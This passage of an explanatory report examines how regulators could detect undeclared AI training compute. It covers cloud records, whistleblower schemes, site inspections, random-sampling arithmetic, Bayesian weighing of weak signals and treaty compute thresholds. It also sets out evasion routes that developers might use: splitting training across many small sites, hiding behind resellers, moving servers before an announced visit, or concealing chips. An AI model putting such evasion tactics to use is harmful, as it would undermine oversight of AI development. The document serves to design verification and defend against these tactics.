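Chip-hours are particularly good for ruling customers out. A customer that rented 800 H100s for 60 days could have performed at most 8.2×10²⁴ FLOP, even at the chips' theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers, so it cannot have reached 10²⁵ FLOP on them. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for the same period could have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP at the usual rate, but it may have been answering requests rather than training. The traffic records could help to distinguish the two, and the auditor could then ask the customer for an explanation.

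Customers object that the records reveal trade secrets even without any content. A reader can infer from a sudden rise in chip-hours that a new model is coming, and the largest cloud companies also develop models that compete with their customers'. But the cloud company already has these figures, so the added risk comes mainly from the regulator's copy. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting quarterly totals and requesting details only when a total crosses a threshold.

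The cost of the checks depends on the amount of compute that triggers them. At 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, which would cost $17 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Few customers spend that much, and a cloud company probably knows them well already. Reaching 10²³ FLOP would cost about $174,000, so checks at that level would cover many ordinary businesses. Small cloud companies would find these checks hardest to carry out, and some customers might move to providers in countries without the rule.

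Resellers are another weakness. If a cloud company rents 2,000 chips to a reseller with 40 customers, the company may know only the reseller's name. The reseller would have to carry out the same checks on its customers, but a reseller that wanted to attract secretive customers could do them badly.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a holding that has left no trace outside the company. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of its interior. The photographs led outside experts to raise their estimates of Israel's nuclear arsenal considerably, and Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for the disclosure.

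The AI Office has a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, with measures to keep submissions confidential, according to Verdict. The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive forbids employers from punishing staff who report breaches, but it offers no reward. The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool.

The protection is for reporting breaches, and a small holding may not be one. An engineer who tells the AI Office that her employer has 300 undeclared H100s may be revealing a lawful business secret. She would be safer if she had reason to think the employer had broken a rule, for example by leaving a stage of training out of its compute total.

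California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This protection does not cover an electrician who connects racks, although the state's general employment law protects people who report illegal acts. From 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, which should give the first evidence of how much people use the law.

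The United States also pays for information in some fields. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it paid $255 million to 47 people. It received about 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A regulator that offers rewards therefore needs staff to sort through the tips.

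An employee of an AI company could seek a reward under the SEC's whistleblower scheme if the company had misled its investors, perhaps by claiming to have a cluster that didn't exist. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made employees sign agreements giving up their right to such rewards. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of export-control fines.

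Whistleblower rewards tied to the size of the fine may be too small under the AI laws. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 10% to 30% share of the maximum would be $100,000 to $300,000. Many engineers at leading laboratories earn more than that in a year, and a whistleblower may never work in the industry again.

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *p* of reporting a hidden holding in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

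1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider has a 2% chance of reporting within a year, the chance of at least one report is 64% with 50 insiders and 10% with five. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the 2% and colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear do not act independently. Still, insiders are probably more likely to expose a cluster that needs a large staff than a single rack that two people look after.

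### Visiting a suspect site

If a tip, an invoice and an electricity record all point to the same warehouse, an inspector could go inside to count the servers, read serial numbers from a sample of chips, photograph the meters and ask for the names of any tenants. The inspection would show what hardware is present that day, but not what the chips had been used for, because the operator can delete models and datasets before letting the inspector in.

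Inspectors need legal authority to enter a site. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes only powers to request documents and evaluate the model. The AI Office could therefore test a model it knew about but might have no right to enter a warehouse where it suspected someone was training another. It might have to rely on a national authority with powers of entry, such as the police or a tax office.

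Small holdings are easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 300 chips weigh about five tonnes, and one lorry could take them away overnight. Servers for ten thousand chips would weigh more than 160 tonnes, and removing them would probably take days and attract attention. A day's notice may therefore be acceptable at a large site, but at a small one it would leave enough time to remove the chips before inspectors arrive. The IAEA's *additional protocol*, a stronger agreement that most states have accepted, generally requires 24 hours' notice for access to undeclared locations, but only two hours for buildings on a site where inspectors are already working.

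A right to inspect suspect sites may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, but none is known to have done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if the inspectors find nothing.

### Random checks of exempt sites

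A regulator can visit randomly chosen sites without accusing anyone. Random visits are also one of the few ways to check holders who say they are exempt or below the threshold, because they require no evidence against a particular site. The regulator does need a list of sites to choose from, which could come from insurers, grid companies or short declarations by the holders.

Suppose there are *N* sites on the list, *d* of them are violators, and inspectors visit *n* at random. Each violator has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping a visit, so the chance that all of them escape is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. If the regulator is willing to accept a chance β of missing them all, the number of visits it needs is:

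*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

For 1,000 sites with 10 violators and an accepted risk of 5%, β^(1/*d*) is 0.05^(0.1), or 0.741. The regulator needs 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or 259 visits, for a 95% chance of reaching at least one violator. On average, these visits would reach only two or three of the ten.

The formula assumes that an inspector who visits a violator always recognises it. In practice, the operator might lock a room or claim that a commercial model is an experiment. If inspectors recognise a violator with probability *r*, they need to make 1/*r* times as many visits:

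| Violators among 1,000 sites | Visits if inspectors always recognise one | If they recognise 80% | If they recognise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 5 | 451 | 564 | 902 |
| 10 | 259 | 324 | 518 |
| 50 | 59 | 73 | 117 |
| 100 | 30 | 37 | 60 |

"Not possible" means that even a visit to every site would not give a 95% chance. With a single violator and an 80% chance of recognition, one round of visits gives at most an 80% chance. A second visit would help only if the inspectors had missed the violation by chance. If the operator had hidden the chips behind a false wall, the inspectors would probably miss them again.

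Random checks can therefore show whether violations are common, but they are poor at finding an isolated one. A regulator could estimate the recognition rate by staging violations at some sites and recording how often inspectors notice them. Without such a test, the 95% figure may be badly wrong.

If each visit takes two people three days, including travel and the written report, 259 visits amount to about 1,550 working days, or nearly eight full-time inspectors. That is a large commitment for an office of 140 people, but a ministry could probably staff it. Spreading the visits over several years would reduce the number of inspectors needed each year. With 100 visits a year, the chance of reaching at least one of ten violators is 65% in the first year and 96% after three, if the regulator draws a new random sample each year and the violators do not change. A developer could finish several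 training runs in those three years.

The regulator can also concentrate inspections on the most important sites, as the IAEA does by inspecting the most sensitive material more often. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sites are large enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. Inspectors could visit all of those and 159 of the other 900. They would visit every large violator, and if all ten violators were small, they would have an 86% chance of visiting at least one.

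All these figures are less reliable when inspectors cannot enter some sites. If 50 of the 1,000 sites belonged to the military and all ten violators were among them, the inspectors could visit the other 950 and find nothing. A government could cover any sensitive equipment at those sites and send its own security-cleared staff to count the racks and check that the work is exclusively for defence. A foreign regulator would then have to trust that government's report.

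## Combining the evidence and deciding how small a holding to look for

A regulator can't inspect every building that might contain chips, so it has to decide which suspicions to pursue, usually from a few weak signs. For example, a warehouse may use more electricity than its business should need, and its tenant may have bought servers from a distributor with no website. Either sign could be innocent, but the two together are more suspicious, and the regulator can use simple arithmetic to work out how much more.

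### How weak signs add up

The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is how many times as probable the sign is if a hidden holding exists than if it does not. If 50% of buildings with a hidden holding have unexplained electricity use, and 5% of other buildings do, the ratio is 50 ÷ 5, or 10. If 50% of buildings with a hidden holding have a suspicious server purchase, and 10% of other buildings do, the ratio is 5.

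The auditor also needs a starting estimate. Suppose one building in 100 has a hidden holding, which makes the odds 1 to 99. If the two signs are independent, the auditor multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

The odds become 1 × 10 × 5 to 99, or 50 to 99. The probability is 50 ÷ 149, so it has risen from 1% to about 34%.

Counting buildings gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 buildings have hidden holdings, and 25 of those show both signs. About 50 of the other 9,900 also show both. A regulator that visited all 75 buildings with both signs would find a hidden holding in a third of them, which is a good use of inspectors' time. But it would miss the other 75 hidden holdings, which show one sign or neither. If it visited every building with at least one sign, it would find 75 of the 100 hidden holdings, but it would need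 about 1,500 visits, and only one in 20 would find anything.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If one building in 10,000 has a hidden holding, the same two signs raise the probability to just 0.5%. The signs are therefore much more useful for checking a short list of suspected buildings than for searching a whole country.

Auditors have measured very few of these ratios, partly because they know of few hidden holdings to measure them on. If the first ratio could be from 5 to 20 and the second from 2 to 10, the probability could be from 9% to 67%, so reporting 34% without that range would greatly overstate the estimate's precision.

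### When two signs come from one source

Suppose the first sign is a building permit for an unusually large electrical supply, and the second is a newspaper article about a secret computing hall. If the reporter relied only on the same permit, the article has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the auditor has seen the permit, and the correct probability is 10 ÷ 109, or 9%. Multiplying the odds by 5 for the article would give 34%, almost four times the correct figure.

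Leaks cause the same problem. A former employee may write to the regulator, talk to a journalist and post anonymously on a forum. If she misunderstood what was in the building, all three accounts are wrong.

Signs from different sources can also be correlated. Suppose 50% of buildings with hidden holdings have large chillers, against 10% of other buildings, a ratio of 5. Buildings that use a lot of electricity tend to need chillers whatever they are used for. If 40% of the buildings with unexplained electricity use but no hidden holdings have large chillers, the ratio for chillers falls to 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25, and the two signs together give only an 11% probability of hidden holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and electricity records as independent, which therefore seems too optimistic.

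*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes combining scattered public records, much as banks combine records to detect money laundering. It mentions a Ukrainian group that built a tool to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. Pooling records would make it easier to notice that a permit, a purchase and a job advertisement concern the same building. It would also make it easier to count the same information twice, unless each entry states its original source.

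### Choosing the next check

An auditor with a 34% suspicion could look for more evidence, but only some evidence would affect what happens next. Suppose the regulator will send inspectors if the probability exceeds 50% and close the case if it falls below 10%. The auditor can afford one more check:

| Possible check | Positive if there is a hidden holding | Positive if there is not | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
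|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellite image | 60% | 40% | 43% | 25% |
| Landlord's list of tenants and their meter readings | 90% | 10% | 82% | 5% |

The rates are illustrative. Here, the satellite image would be a waste of money, because neither result would lead the regulator to send inspectors or close the case. The landlord's records would lead to one of those decisions whatever they showed. If the suspicion had started at 45%, a positive image would have raised it to 55%, enough for the regulator to send inspectors, so a weak check can be worth buying when the decision is close.

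If missing a hidden holding would do five times as much harm as a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the probability that one exists exceeds one in six. A regulator with those priorities should send inspectors at 34% without checking further first.

If the building could hold at most 300 H100s, the regulator might have no rule to enforce, so establishing the building's size may be more useful than gathering further evidence that chips are present.

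### Which methods work at which size

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared ways of finding hidden computing at four sizes. The table follows their written analysis:

| H100-equivalents | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity records | Documents and informants | If the owner actively conceals the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Work well | Demand is very hard to miss | Many staff and public records | Difficult to hide, but still possible |
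| 10,000 | Mostly work | Demand is visible, but could belong to a factory | Usually some traces | Nobody can rule out a hidden site |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hotel or hospital | Demand looks like that of a cold store | Fewer traces | Physical methods are unreliable even without concealment |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | Lost among millions of businesses | Very few traces | Almost nothing to find from outside |

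The methods also differ in whose help they require. Anyone can buy satellite images, but getting electricity records depends on the utility's cooperation. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures than satellites and from better angles, which may help with medium-sized sites, but a government can refuse to let them fly over.

Koopmanschap and Barten briefly consider two other methods. Intelligence agencies could look for the network traffic of a training run, but most of that traffic stays inside the building, so outsiders would see only occasional downloads and uploads. Sensors could pick up the vibration and noise of cooling equipment, even underground. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

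The comparison is part of a larger argument about international agreements to limit AI. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impracticable. An inspector can watch a known chip whether it belongs to a group of 100 or 100,000, and each new chip comes from one of a few factories. But a smaller hidden site is harder to tell apart from other buildings, and there are more buildings like it.

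This argument is persuasive about physical detection, but their confidence in the other two tasks depends on strict controls that do not yet exist. They assume that governments could halt chip production or shut down a site if monitoring failed, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Under today's much looser export controls, sellers have already lost track of large numbers of chips. Tracking could therefore fail before anyone has to search for small buildings.

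The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents also calls for caution because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on one study, the test of Clymer's image classifier. That test can show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable.

The forum summary *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that a pause in AI development could be enforced as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a developer willing to train for about ten months could reach 10²⁶ FLOP with just under 10,000 H100s, so a site below the supposed limit of detection could train a model above every compute threshold now in force.

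### Adding layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, put less weight on finding buildings. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure electricity use and similar signals
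- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images and public records only supplement the other evidence in this scheme. The two kinds of external device can observe only the chips they are attached to, so auditors would probably have to learn about a hidden site from people who know of it or from records of chip sales.

Suppose whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, the three layers that rely on people, each have a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But a small, loyal team might neither report the site nor admit to it in an interview, which would leave only the 40% chance from intelligence work. Baker and colleagues accept that how well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on the people involved. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that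 intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's help, which would be useful in such a case.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, would track chips rather than rely on detecting data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. Most data centres contain none of these chips, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. A search for data centres would therefore bother many owners with nothing to declare, including governments with classified networks. Scher and Thiergart still favour monitoring both chips and data centres, and they think monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic rules, where owners are less likely to have a state helping them hide.

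A reader of Koopmanschap and Barten's forum post objected that many supporters of a pause would still allow people to use existing models. Inspectors would then find thousands of busy chips and have to verify that none were training a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but their link to the outside would be fast enough only for users' text, not for the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. This would make a large training run very inefficient, though 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months. The limit also works only on chips that inspectors can reach.

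Layers don't have to catch every violation to be worthwhile. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong essay, considers a cheat that must stay hidden. Such a cheat should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a fine of €15 million and a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €750,000. A company that would save €2 million by staying off the record could still expect to gain, but a 20% chance of detection would raise the expected penalty to €3 million. The calculation assumes that a regulator can prove the violation, which is difficult if a missing chip or a wrong total could be an honest mistake.

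### Where treaty proposals draw the line

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed specify thresholds. They are a proposal for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. Some limit the speed of a cluster as well as total training compute, and the table converts those speeds into the number of H100s that would reach them at the chip's peak rate.

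| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | 10²² FLOP; clusters of 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

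The prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000. The three lower cluster limits are below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work reliably, so these agreements would depend mainly on declarations and chip tracking.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about half a million dollars. Running continuously, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the same draft would prohibit training. One such cluster is therefore a minor concern. The low limit makes more sense as a defence against splitting a large holding into small clusters, because 60 of these clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

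### Whether to raise or lower the thresholds

Erben and colleagues instead want to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Their study for the Joint Research Centre gives their own opinion, not the Commission's. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

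One set of forecasts shows how hard it is to plan for the current threshold. For three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the estimated number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007. If a thorough evaluation takes one person six months, the 40 people working on safety at the AI Office could complete 80 a year if they did nothing else, which is more than enough for 20 models but far too few for several hundred.

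Raising the threshold would give the regulator only temporary relief. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, developers would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also consider setting it automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but warn that leading developers could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

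The main argument for lower thresholds is that training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, and another that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. If both trends continued, a training run that needed a 10 MW site would need 2.1 MW a year later and 0.4 MW after two years, which is below the EU's threshold for energy reporting.

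Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends largely on its purpose. It should rise if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, because developers with the most chips also benefit from better methods and will probably stay ahead, but it has to fall if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models. They also note that society may learn to cope with an ability that once seemed dangerous, and that the Commission can designate a risky model below the threshold.

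Designation works well for models that the Commission has seen. It is less helpful for a model that its developer has kept private, because the Commission would need to know about the model first. A lower threshold would not by itself reveal that model either, but it would oblige the developer to declare it and give the regulator a reason to penalise a failure to do so.

**Training spread over several sites.** Scher and Thiergart worry that a developer could divide a large training run between many small clusters, such as 100,000 H100s in 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each data centre would draw about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, which is too little to find it reliably from its electricity use. They suppose such a run might cost 30% more than one at a single site, an increase a government could easily afford. They conclude that monitoring may have to cover fairly small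 data centres.

Spreading out also creates risks for the cheat, because each site needs staff, a power supply and a landlord or builder. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, and records found there could lead them to the others. With a 2% chance per site, they would have a 33% chance of finding at least one. Splitting is therefore most dangerous when individual sites are very hard to find.

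A rule that covers small clusters raises privacy concerns because it reaches universities, hospitals and perhaps eventually people with powerful gaming computers. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. They warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Scher and Thiergart recognise the privacy costs, but expect the danger from advanced AI to outweigh them in most cases. Some kinds of monitoring are less intrusive than others. A camera at the door can show that servers have not left the building, and it gives inspectors no access to the developer's program or data.

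Erben and colleagues fear that a low threshold would burden small developers and research institutions. But *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, another forum post, argues that small businesses would need to do little more than record where their chips came from. It suggests that regulators could usually skip the audit for a company with 16 H100s unless they suspected it of exploiting a loophole.

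The reply is reasonable if the duty is that light. Renting 16 H100s for a year costs about $350,000 at $2.50 an hour each. A short declaration would add very little to that, but a $50,000 yearly audit would add 14%. Scher and Thiergart also suggest offering tax incentives or other support to owners of a few chips who move them into large data centres. This would reduce the number of places to inspect, though some owners would object to putting sensitive work in someone else's building.

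Regulators similarly need many more inspectors to cover smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 if the threshold is 0.1 MW. At six working days per visit, inspecting every site above 10 MW once would take 10 to 40 inspectors one year. Inspecting every site above 0.1 MW would take 300 to 900, and would still miss any warehouse, factory or office not labelled as a data centre.
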